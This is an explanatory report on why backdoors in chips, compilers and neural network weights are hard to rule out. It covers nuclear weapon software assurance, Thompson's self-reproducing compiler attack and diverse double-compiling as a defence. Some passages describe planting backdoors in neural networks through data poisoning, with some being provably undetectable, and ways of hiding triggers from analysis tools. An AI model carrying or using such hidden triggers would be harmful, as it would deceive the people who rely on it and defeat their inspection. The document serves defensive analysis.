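# Limits of inspecting acquired hardware, compilers and neural networks for hidden backdoors

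## What counts as a hidden backdoor, and why is its absence hard to show?

A backdoor is unexpected behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a chip, program or trained neural network and can set off. Its two main parts are the trigger, which is the input, signal or condition that sets the behaviour off, and the payload, which is what happens then. Until the trigger arrives, the chip, program or network works as specified. An army or a power company that buys a processor or a trained model can therefore watch it work correctly for years and learn very little about what it would do on one particular input.

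A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes combinational triggers, which need certain internal signals to coincide, from sequential triggers, which need a series of events over many clock cycles and so contain a counter or some other memory. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating Trojans in chip design code, sorts Trojan payloads into changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance.

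Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, noted that no technical definition of "backdoor" had ever won wide consensus, and proposed that a mechanism must meet three tests together (intent, consent and access). Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, require an intentional construct that opens up privileged functions or information. Their definition suits routers and servers, but it suits a weapon's electronics less well, since a circuit that shuts a chip down on command gives nobody access. The broader definition above covers the shutdown too.

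### Planted or accidental

A backdoor and an ordinary bug can have identical effects but differ in intent. Thomas and Francillon make this distinction precise by comparing three versions of a system: the one the developer intended, the one that actually exists, and the one the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third. An accidental flaw is present only in the actual system, because the developer didn't intend it and the user doesn't expect it.

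Sometimes the code itself shows that a backdoor was deliberate. One D-Link router skipped its login for any browser that sent a fixed identification string, and nobody writes such a check by mistake. All eleven real-world backdoors that Thomas and Francillon tabulate are this blatant. That probably reflects what analysts manage to find, mostly by slow manual work, more than what exists.

The harder case is a backdoor whose trigger is a bug, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker overwrite memory. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor and conclude that nobody can tell it from an accident on technical evidence alone. Their example is a version of the Nginx web server modified by Andriesse and Bos, who used a deliberate programming error as the trigger and scattered the payload through the program as fragments of misaligned instructions. Records of who changed which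 line may help, as they did with a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003, but a buyer of finished parts rarely has them. So an inspector who wants to rule out every backdoor must also rule out every exploitable bug.

### One system, from chip design to weights

A defence ministry might buy a complete sensor unit, with a custom chip, its firmware, an application program, and a neural network that classifies what the sensor picks up.

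A chip begins as a list of requirements. Engineers turn these into design code, add circuit blocks licensed from other firms, and use software tools to convert the design into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and then into a physical layout. An employee, a block vendor, a tool vendor or an intruder on the design firm's network could insert a backdoor during this process. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to custom chips. It has 18 categories of compromise, including requirements, design software and third-party blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. A companion NSA report also covers later stages, including wafer manufacturing, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation, according to Rambus, a chip technology company.

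Foundry staff have the complete layout and could add or swap logic cells. The packagers, testers and shippers who handle the parts afterwards could substitute others. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, point out that no single company sees the whole supply chain.

Thummala and colleagues think tampering with firmware, the low-level software stored in the device, is most plausible during programming, repair, refurbishment or depot work, when legitimate reprogramming can hide it. For chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) lists ten threats, including malicious counterfeits, a swapped configuration file and a doctored copy of the design software. Rambus notes that the 2026 guidance for custom chips does not cover firmware or software, so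 a ministry that followed it fully would still have to examine most of the sensor unit.

The next places where a backdoor could be hidden are the application program and the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. The programmers could plant a backdoor in the source, as could anyone who wrote a library they use. Whoever controls the compiler could add one that appears nowhere in the source. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that would do this and also pass the behavior on to its own later versions.

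The last component is the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who supplies training data, runs the training, fine-tunes the model or hosts the file could alter its behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the life-cycle stage at which they occur. According to slides by its researcher Vassilev, an attacker needs to corrupt about 0.001% of the training data, or one item in 100,000, to induce failures. Weights also have nothing like source code, where a reader can ask why a line is there, and a single weight usually has no purpose that anyone could state.

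### Finding a backdoor and certifying that there is none

Black-box inspection examines only a part's inputs and outputs, while white-box inspection gives the inspector full access to its internals (source code, layout or weights). Buyers are often limited to black-box inspection. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) found that third-party purchasers of chips rarely have the equipment to detect malicious circuits, or the training to use it for more complicated inspections.

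Much white-box work on chips depends on comparing them with a golden reference, a design file or part known to be clean. Thummala and colleagues warn that reading the images without one becomes subjective and error-prone. But someone has to establish that the reference is clean. If the Trojan was inserted at the design stage and is in the design file, a faithfully manufactured chip will match the file and pass.

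An inspection's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a backdoor that is present, and its false-alarm rate is how often it flags something that is not a backdoor. Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured both in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team emulated ten altered cells on each of four chips, and a second team looked for them by comparing electron-microscope images with the design files. The second team found all thirty on the three older chips. On the newest, with features of 28 nanometres, it found seven of ten and raised 360 false alarms among roughly 1.5 million cells, and somebody has to recheck each alarm.

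These figures matter most when an inspection finds nothing. An inspector who finds a backdoor can prove it is there by pointing to the circuit or triggering the payload, but a clean result is only as reliable as the inspection is sensitive. Suppose that 1 in 100 parts carries a backdoor and that an inspection with 70% sensitivity clears a given part. The chance that this part has a backdoor falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 330, which may be low enough for a toy manufacturer.

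Even that figure holds only if the real backdoor resembles the ones in the trial, and an adversary who knows the method will choose a different kind. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) made the same point about software, that a detector exists for any particular virus but no detector catches every virus. In practice, certification therefore comes in degrees. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* ties the level to the national impact if the system fails or an adversary subverts it.

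### Why testing fails: one 64-bit value

Suppose a payload runs only when one particular 64-bit number appears at a chip's input. There are 2^64 such numbers, about 1.84 × 10^19. A test rig that tries a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A full day of testing covers about one value in 214,000, so its sensitivity is roughly 0.0005%.

A thousand rigs working in parallel would finish the search in seven months. But an attacker can counter this for far less money by using a 128-bit trigger, which needs a somewhat larger comparison circuit and multiplies the search time by 2^64, to around 10^22 years for a single rig. Requiring two 64-bit values in succession has the same effect.

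All of this concerns black-box testing. An inspector with the netlist can skip the search and look for the circuit that does the comparing. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes analyses that flag logic by how many signals feed into it and whether it can reach an output. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, describes a software equivalent called MineSweeper. This tool, by Brumley and colleagues, traces the paths through a program, records the condition for taking each one, and uses a solver to compute an input that satisfies it. It found the trigger in every malware sample its makers tried, in 2 to 28 minutes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the trigger in the next one. An author who expects such a tool can write a condition that defeats the solver, for instance by comparing a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored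 value, so that the solver would have to invert the hash.

### Rice's theorem and Cohen's result

Better tools will catch more, but none will give the right answer for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for all of them. This applies to whether any input makes a program send out the key, but not to whether the program's text contains the word *login*, which a simple search can settle.

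No program can detect every backdoor without error, because Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains the connection for viruses, and the same argument applies to backdoors. If a perfect detector existed, one could take any program P, wrap it so that it can do no damage itself, and write a new program that first runs P and then runs a payload. The new program would misbehave exactly when P stops, so the detector's result would reveal whether P stops, for any P, which Turing proved impossible.

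Fred Cohen had reached the same conclusion more directly for viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. He gave the argument in his 1984 text and then in a journal paper, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987). If a procedure D could recognise every virus, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D answers "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong. Selçuk and colleagues report that Steinparz found a small gap in this argument, which fails if D is itself a virus, and that Cohen later gave a proof from Turing's result that does not rely on the contradictory program. They also describe a stronger finding by Chess and White that, in theory, there are viruses that no program can detect without false alarms, even when the analyst has a sample and understands it completely.

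These theorems concern a single method that must work on all programs. They don't rule out a proof that one particular program is clean, although people sometimes read them that way. Programs can also be written to be provable, in a restricted language or with annotations that a checker can verify step by step, and a buyer may refuse all others. Evans observes that a detector can avoid every miss by rejecting every program. Such a detector is useless, but a checker that accepts only programs with a valid proof is a workable version of the same idea, though it will reject some harmless programs.

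The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. In principle, one could settle any question about a real computer by running it through all its possible states. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81). Selçuk and colleagues add that several versions of virus detection with a bound on length or running time are solvable but NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in the worst case. Strictly speaking, then, Rice's theorem does not cover a chip taken by itself, or a neural network that turns an input of fixed size into an output in a fixed number of steps. The obstacle in these cases is the size of the search. For neural networks, separate theorems also show that some planted backdoors are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

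### Cost, statistics and proof

Inspection faces three kinds of limits, which differ in how far more effort can overcome them. The first is a limit of resources. Both the 585 years and the days to weeks that Thummala and colleagues give for a thorough forensic examination of one device are limits of this kind, and faster equipment or a better method would reduce them. The second is statistical and arises when the inspector examines only some of the parts, or uses a method that sometimes misses backdoors. The result is then a probability, which more samples can improve but never make certain. Destructive methods always have this limit, because nobody has taken apart the chips that go into service. The third is a theorem that no method of a stated class can succeed under stated assumptions. More money or time can't overcome it, so the buyer has to change the problem, for example by demanding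 a program that comes with its own proof.

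## What assurance do nuclear weapon and command systems demand?

Nuclear surety is the United States term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. DoD (2014), the Defense Department's manual on the subject, sets four standards. Each calls for "positive measures", meaning features or procedures whose specific purpose is to keep something from happening. The measures must:

1. keep a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or its crew jettisons it;
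2. keep anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. keep those same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. keep weapons adequately secure.

A backdoor that armed a bomb on an outsider's signal would breach the second standard. One that quietly stopped a missile from launching would breach none of the first three, which cover only what a weapon must never do. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver describes the conflict between safety and reliability as the "Always/Never" problem. A weapon must always work when its owners want it to and never otherwise, yet every added safety device is one more part that could fail when the order is genuine.

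None of the four standards states a probability. For accidents, the numbers come from a letter written in 1968.

### One in a billion and one in a million

By the late 1960s, according to Weaver, US agencies were calculating the risk of accidental detonation in incompatible ways. Some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others also multiplied by the chance of an accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set the units in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission dated 14 March 1968.

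*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the letter's limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal storage and operation, it must not exceed 1 in 10^9 per warhead lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a fuel fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed 1 in 10^6 per warhead exposure or accident. The second limit assumes the accident has happened, so showing that accidents are rare does not help meet it. If 4,000 warheads were each exactly at the first limit, the chance of any premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions over their lifetimes would be about 1 in 250,000.

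Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which in Walske's letter was the physical acceleration of launch. They also cover only detonations caused by component malfunctions when the weapon receives no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring and control.

Nobody can demonstrate numbers like these by testing. Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls a failure probability of one in a million almost impossible to verify, because the tests would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever make for the weapons. The accident record is even less help. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had involved a complete weapon (several didn't), the record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detonation risk of up to about 9% per accident.

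Engineers therefore base their safety argument on the design. They put two safety subsystems in series, each with a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, a level that a laboratory can realistically test. If the two fail independently, both will fail with a probability of at most 1 in 1 million. They also put barriers around the detonation-critical parts to keep stray energy out.

### Why a backdoor has no failure rate

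Heat, impact and ageing damage components regardless of how much harm the failure would cause, so an engineer can test a switch a few thousand times and estimate how often it will fail in service. With a backdoor, the adversary decides when the fault occurs. The payload almost certainly runs if the trigger arrives, but may never run otherwise. Any average failure rate would therefore depend on the adversary's intentions, which no hardware test can measure.

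A weapon could contain a backdoor and still meet the Walske criteria. Suppose the backdoor has a 64-bit trigger, and a burning circuit feeds a million random numbers into the logic that checks for it. The chance of a match is about 1 in 18 trillion, far below the limit of one in a million. The wording of the letter doesn't rule out the backdoor either, since a payload that runs as its designer intended is not a malfunction.

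The assumption that subsystems fail independently is also weaker against an adversary. Multiplying two failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 is valid if the subsystems fail for unrelated reasons, but someone who has tampered with both can make them fail together.

For deliberate faults, the Air Force relies instead on rules about who examines a system and what they must look for.

### Two grades of analysis

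The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020, last changed in August 2022) sets out the rules. They centre on "critical signals", the commands that authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, validate its target, or make it safe again. The manual's definition of software includes scripts, configuration files, data files, the logic that a buyer loads into a programmable chip, and the fixed logic of a custom chip. The manual therefore covers a Trojan in a chip that handles launch commands as well as a bug in a program.

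The Department of the Air Force has two grades of independent analysis. The lighter one, Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), establishes that software meets the safety requirements, on the assumption that any defects are accidental. It applies, for instance, to parts that pass on targeting data and to much of the test equipment. The stricter one, Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), includes all of this and a search for intentional faults. It applies to parts that initiate, validate or could alter a critical signal, and to anything that shares their memory or their programmable chip. Relaying an encrypted command does not by itself require an NSCCA, because a part that only relays the command cannot change it in a meaningful way.

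An NSCCA team must write its own procedures for finding sabotage and protect its own work against it. If the team finds something that looks deliberate, it reports the finding directly to the Air Force Safety Center's nuclear branch.

Both kinds of team must be independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work. A team can't belong to the same company as the developer, and if both are government bodies, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. A developer can't hire a former analyst onto the same program for three years or one full release cycle, whichever is longer. Analysts sign nondisclosure agreements and keep their methods from the developer, and their fault reports should not reveal which procedure found the fault.

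This secrecy makes sense against an adversary who adapts to the inspection, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the inspectors are. The manual doesn't estimate an NSCCA's sensitivity or set a minimum that a team must reach. It requires a serious search for sabotage by people with no stake in the product, which is much more than most buyers get, but it gives no probability that could be compared with Walske's.

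Both analyses should end with the team recompiling the software from the source code it has examined and comparing the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. A match rules out the simplest fraud, in which a developer shows the analysts one program and ships another. The team gets its compiler from the original supplier, not the developer, but it should be the same compiler the developer used. If the supplier's compiler inserts a backdoor, both copies of the program may contain it and still match.

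Analysts also evaluate the source code, which must be understandable and easy to audit even if a tool generated it. The manual doesn't mention neural networks, and it is hard to see how their weights could satisfy this rule.

### Compilers, operating systems and chips

The Department of the Air Force does not certify compilers, but they should be mature products from a reputable source, and the Safety Center may disqualify a vendor based on threat data. Developers must also obtain compilers in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code, for example through a "blind buy", in which the seller doesn't know that the customer is building a nuclear weapon system. A blind buy is a sensible defence against a copy doctored for one customer, but not against a backdoor that the vendor ships to everyone.

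Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if the source code is available and they have reviewed it as thoroughly as certification requires. The one large exception is a real-time operating system, the software that schedules tasks to strict deadlines. Developers need not analyse its source code if it keeps programs in separate memory partitions and has been on sale for at least five years, with regular fixes and few changes to its scheduler.

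Five years of sales is weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger no customer has ever sent, though it is decent evidence against ordinary bugs, which customers run into and complain about.

Another rule bans unused code. The preferred check is to run tests and record which statements they execute. This would reveal a payload in separate statements as code that never ran, but it would probably miss a payload like the one Andriesse and Bos hid in a web server using fragments of misaligned instructions.

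General-purpose computers are too complex for the most sensitive work. The manual bars them from any component that affects critical signals and suggests limiting them to jobs such as testing equipment or checking security credentials. If critical data must pass through one, a second, separately configured computer can validate the data.

For programmable chips, the weapon system must check the logic file each time it loads, unless the file is permanently fused into the chip. The analysts must also verify that the file matches the design code, for example by comparing netlists. These checks cover what the developer put into the chip but not the circuits that were there when it left the factory.

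For custom chips, the demand is stricter: analysts must verify that the production chip is logically equivalent to its design source code, using "more sophisticated" methods to make sure that nobody added logic after the design went to the manufacturer. This may be the hardest requirement in the manual to meet. It doesn't specify a method, sample size or acceptable error rate, and even with the design files, the inspectors in the trial by Puschner, Moos and colleagues missed some of the altered cells on the newest chip. Like any golden reference, the source code must also be clean, and only the source review can establish that.

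The manual has no chapter on the circuits of ready-made processors, though it advises developers to buy off-the-shelf components through channels that protect the supply chain. It does not mention the three assurance levels in the National Security Agency's guidance on chips. A nuclear weapon would presumably belong at the top level, but that level would be chosen for the severity of the consequences and wouldn't show how likely an inspector is to find a Trojan.

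### The exemption for commercial software

One passage in DAFMAN 91-119 frees some commercial software from both the safety criteria and independent verification. It applies only to software that controls essential facility systems, which support the weapons on the ground, in places such as maintenance and storage buildings. Software there can qualify in any of three ways:

- It is built into a commercial component, is identical in every copy, and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorisation.
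- It has been on the market for at least five years under a commercial or common open-source licence, and the facility uses it as its makers intended.
- Its failure could not affect safety under the four surety standards, and the facility has other protection against such a failure.

The program office should still describe the software and explain the exclusion when applying for certification. The passage does not exempt software that handles critical signals. But the five-year route uses the same reasoning as the operating system rule and has the same weakness.

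### Command, control and communications

Nuclear weapons are part of a much larger system. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the tools that help leaders decide, and the links that carry their orders. According to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), NC3 consists of more than 200 disparate systems with no common operating system or programming language. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He added that he couldn't really explain why, because engineers had built the system fifty years earlier along many different pathways.

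DAFMAN 91-119 covers only part of this network. An instruction from Air Force Global Strike Command applies the manual to targeting software for intercontinental missiles, but refers readers to a different document for the software that processes incoming messages at launch centres. The Defense Department's minimum standards for securing nuclear command communications are secret, apart from their title.

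Hayes obtained a redacted copy of Strategic Command's June 2020 instruction SI 526-01 under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The services must measure this probability, but Strategic Command leaves it out when calculating the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In Hayes's example, if a missile is 90% reliable and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving the order and acting on it, the overall chance of success is only 76.5%.

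The measured reliabilities are secret, but the released copy includes a grading scale for the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, based on twelve months of connectivity results. A rate of 99% is green and anything below 96% is red. Those rates are a long way from one in a billion, and they measure only how often a link works in peacetime. A backdoor that waited for a real launch order would not lower the score. Hayes doubts the figures even without sabotage, citing Ashton Carter's 1987 argument that links would drop out and return as an attack unfolded, so no single probability of connection would mean much.

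Measurement of the command procedures starts when the launch message is sent, so it excludes warning sensors and decision aids, which operate earlier. Strategic Command has a separate instruction for missile warning, which Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* examines. SI 526-01 sets no figure for decision support.

The gap matters more as artificial intelligence enters the network. Hayes reported in March 2026 that Strategic Command's leaders have called for AI in NC3 to give commanders "decision advantage" and to monitor the network, while promising that "humans will always stay in control". That promise covers who makes the decision but sets no standard for the model that informs them, and a commander could be fully in control while reading a warning that an adversary had arranged. Hayes notes that the metrics in SI 526-01 don't cover the typical failures of AI,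 such as false alarms or errors under hostile inputs, though Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

### Protecting warheads from subversion

The Air Force is responsible for missiles and aircraft, but the warheads and bombs come from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. NNSA's Nuclear Enterprise Assurance Division has the main responsibility for cyber risks to the computing inside weapons and in the equipment that connects to them. One example is the control unit of the B61-12 bomb. The division also shares responsibility for factory systems, where a backdoor in a machine tool could alter the parts it makes.

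The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has examined this work twice. Its *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) compared the NNSA's efforts with six basic practices for managing cyber risk. For computing in weapons, the NNSA had adopted or was adopting most of them, but it had no strategy for threats specific to weapons. Its oversight of suppliers was less consistent, and three of the seven contractors that run NNSA sites did not believe their contracts required them to monitor their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

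The second report, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), looked at individual systems. As of May 2023, the NNSA had no official definition or inventory of nuclear weapons IT, although it had detailed information on every component in each weapon. Exercises in 2022, in which experts took a fictional weapon through its life cycle, had also shown that the agency lacked realistic models of cyber threats to its weapons, and it was developing one. Factory systems were a bigger task because the sites may have had hundreds of thousands of them.

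NNSA officials told GAO that older weapon designs such as the W78 contain little computing that is at risk. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more, so the risk is likely to grow.

By July 2026, GAO had listed all nine recommendations from its 2022 report as implemented. The NNSA wrote a cyber assurance strategy for weapons in September 2023 and a year later issued a revised directive that covers weapons computing and requires contractors to monitor their subcontractors. These steps improved management. But GAO's nine recommendations didn't include an inventory or a threat model, so closing them doesn't show that the NNSA now has either. In its notes on the closures, GAO cites plans and directives, not searches of weapon parts for backdoors.

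### Other nuclear states

Other nuclear-armed states have published far less about how they check their weapons. Russia and China have no well-known public counterpart to DAFMAN 91-119, and outsiders can't tell whether engineers there recompile launch software or search it for sabotage. There has been at least one joint statement on AI, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like Strategic Command's promise, it leaves open how anyone would inspect the software that advises the people making that decision.

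## Can a compiler that reproduces its own backdoor be caught?

The Air Force's strictest software review ends with analysts recompiling the source code they have read and comparing the result with the developer's binary. This check is reliable only if the compiler can be trusted. Programmers have known since the 1970s how to make a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs and into every later copy of itself, while its own source code looks clean. An inspector can catch such a compiler with diverse double-compiling (DDC), but needs the compiler's source code and a second compiler that doesn't carry the same attack.

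### An idea from an Air Force report

In the early 1970s, Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested the security of Multics, an operating system that the Air Force wanted to use at the Pentagon. They planted a backdoor by patching the binary of one system routine and leaving its source unchanged. Any program that passed the routine a certain 72-bit key could then read or change any word in the most protected part of the system. They estimated that the job took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report with a commentary.

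A patch like this disappears when someone recompiles the routine from clean source, which is how Honeywell, the manufacturer, kept it from spreading. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver source code so that the customer could recompile the system. Karger and Schell pointed out that a backdoor could survive recompilation if the compiler itself was altered. Most of the system's core was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. Someone could alter the compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the core, and added the alteration itself whenever it compiled a new compiler. Karger and Schell didn't build this, but they estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out. They thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum.

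They did show that a tampered part could spread to other sites. They secretly added a harmless change to the development system at MIT, and it reached every site with the newer model of the machine, including the Pentagon. Nobody noticed it until about a year after the report came out, when it returned an odd error during an audit at General Motors. The report also warned that Honeywell staff without security clearances were writing software for WWMCCS, the US military's worldwide command and control system, on a fairly open time-sharing computer.

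### How Thompson built it

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the idea in the Air Force report and put it into practice. He explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

Thompson began with a compiler that mistranslated one program. When it compiled source code that matched a pattern from the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson knew. This would have let him log in as any user, but even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have spotted the extra lines.

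So he added a second pattern, which matched the source of the compiler itself. When the compiler found a match, it inserted both alterations into the new compiler it was producing. The inserted code therefore had to contain a complete copy of itself. Writing such code is an old programmers' puzzle, solved by storing the program's text as data and printing it twice, once as instructions and once as the stored data.

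Finally, he compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restored the original source. Anyone who then recompiled the compiler from its clean source got another corrupted compiler, and the login program stayed compromised although no source file contained the backdoor.

A compiler binary can pass on something its source doesn't contain, and this happens even without a backdoor. Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. When programmers first add \v to a compiler, they must write the number 11 in the source. Once they have a working binary, they can replace the number with \v, since the existing compiler already translates it correctly. After that, the number 11 appears only in the binary, and each new version gets it from the one before.

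### The code, and the bug that gave it away

Thompson kept his code for decades. Cox asked him for it, published it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), and ran it on a simulator of 1970s Unix. Thompson had finished the code, 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, by June 1975. Cox, who works on the Go programming language, had expected something more elaborate. The code compares each line of source text with a few lines from the login program and the compiler, and adds text when it finds a match. It does nothing if the user asks to see the intermediate text, where the additions would be visible. From the same clean source, a clean compiler produced a binary of 10,724 bytes and the corrupted compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes.

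Thompson tested the attack on another Bell Labs group, PWB, by getting its members to copy his compiler. A bug in that early version added a needless zero byte to the compiler's stored text each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed that the compiler kept growing. Accounts differ on how much they understood. Cox concludes from several retellings that they realised something was wrong and ended up with a clean compiler. Thompson said in 2023 that they broke the mechanism without finding out what it was, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected the attack. Either way, the clue came from a mistake that a more careful attacker would not make, and the version that Cox ran doesn't grow.

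### Diverse double-compiling

Compiler developers routinely run a bootstrap test, in which they have a new compiler compile itself repeatedly and confirm that the output stops changing. This test finds many ordinary errors, but a corrupted compiler can pass it. In Cox's run, the corrupted compiler needed one extra round and then reproduced itself exactly from then on.

DDC brings in a compiler from elsewhere. Others had sketched the idea before David A. Wheeler worked it out in detail and named it. In his notation, the inputs are:

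- cA, the compiler binary under test;
- sA, the source code from which cA supposedly came;
- sP, the source code of the "parent", the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA;
- cT, a second, "trusted" compiler that can compile sP.

The parent is often an earlier version of the same compiler. If the compiler compiles itself, sP and sA are the same. The inspector then takes three steps:

1. Compile sP with cT. The output is a compiler called stage1.
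2. Compile sA with stage1. The output is a compiler called stage2.
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

DDC needs an exact match only at the second step, when stage1 compiles sA. Many people assume that it requires two different compilers to produce the same binary, which they almost never do. Stage1 will look nothing like the original parent, because cT chooses different instructions, perhaps even for a different type of processor. But stage1 and the parent come from the same source, so they should behave alike, and two compilers that behave alike give the same output when they compile sA. Applied to Thompson's compiler, DDC should have yielded the clean 10,724-byte binary, which would not have matched the installed one.

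Wheeler proved this in formal logic using Prover9, an automated theorem prover. In one proof, he assumes that cT compiles sP correctly and that sP describes a compiler that handles sA correctly. Then stage1 does what sP specifies, so stage2 does what sA specifies. If cA is identical to stage2, cA also does what sA specifies. He assumes nothing about where cA came from.

Another proof establishes the opposite direction, that if a faithful, deterministic parent produced cA from sA, stage2 and cA will always be equal. A mismatch therefore means that one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which one, or that anyone acted in bad faith. A third proof supports the assumption that the parent was faithful by deriving it from assumptions about the compiler one generation further back.

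### What a match requires and what it leaves open

The parent compiler, but not the trusted one, must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. Most compilers are, apart from details such as embedded timestamps. The inspector also needs the exact source code of both the compiler being tested and its parent, and must be sure that the trusted compiler doesn't contain an attack that the parent's source would trigger.

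A match shows only that the source accurately describes the binary. The source may still contain a backdoor, including one that looks like an accidental bug. Someone also has to read the parent's source, because an attacker could put the attack openly in the source of one version of a compiler and delete it from the next. If the inspector used the tainted version as sP, stage1 would insert the attack into stage2, which would match cA.

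Wheeler demonstrated DDC on four compilers: tcc, a small C compiler; GCC, the large C compiler used to build much of the world's open-source software; and two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. DDC caught the corrupted one. One case of sabotage is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the argument for DDC rests more on the proofs than on trials.

The trials are more informative about false alarms. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, made many attempts on GCC that they thought should have produced a match but didn't, and they had to work out why. The obstacles included a support library and an outdated form of a standard Unix command. With tcc, one obstacle was a defect in how the compiler handled certain 8-bit values. An inspector should expect similar problems and will have to explain every mismatch before concluding anything about sabotage.

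### Does DDC only move the trust?

In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler answers the objection that the buyer now has to trust cT. He says this was a fair criticism of earlier proposals, which replaced the suspect compiler with a different one, but DDC keeps both and uses one to check the other. To escape detection, an attacker must corrupt the original compiler and also every compiler that anyone uses as cT. The inspector can choose cT after the attack, or write one specially, since it may be slow and only has to compile the parent. cT may even contain backdoors, provided that none of them affects this one compilation. Cox adds that the inspector needn't know which compiler to suspect, because a match means that both are clean or both carry the same backdoor.

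This makes the attack much harder, though how much harder depends on how independent the compilers are. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification do not fail independently, since people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts. Wheeler argues that this doesn't invalidate DDC, because two teams that might well make the same mistake are still very unlikely to invent the same self-copying backdoor by chance.

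The same attacker could, however, target both compilers. An intelligence service that expected DDC could target the few compilers able to build GCC, or something they all depend on, such as the operating system. Wheeler notes that assemblers and loaders are excellent places for a trigger. An inspector can respond by running cT on a different operating system and processor, repeating DDC with several compilers of different ages and origins, or using a formally verified compiler as cT. Each of these makes a shared attack less plausible, but nobody can quantify the remaining chance.

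### Testing the nuclear recompilation rule

Under the Air Force's rule, a compiler that was already corrupted at the supplier would put the same backdoor into the developer's and the analysts' copies of a launch program, and the two would match. The analysts couldn't fix this just by using a different compiler, because their binary would then differ from the developer's almost everywhere, and no method can decide in general whether two different programs do the same thing. DDC avoids the problem by testing the compiler instead. If the compiler passes, and reviewers find nothing wrong in its source or its parent's, a match between the two copies is good evidence that the launch program's binary corresponds to its source.

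The main obstacles are access and labour. A commercial supplier may refuse to give the Air Force its compiler's source code, although Wheeler points out that a third party that both sides trust could run the test. Reading the source would take far longer than running DDC, since the compiler may be much larger than the program it compiles. The Air Force manual leaves compilers uncertified, so both running DDC and reading the source would be new work.

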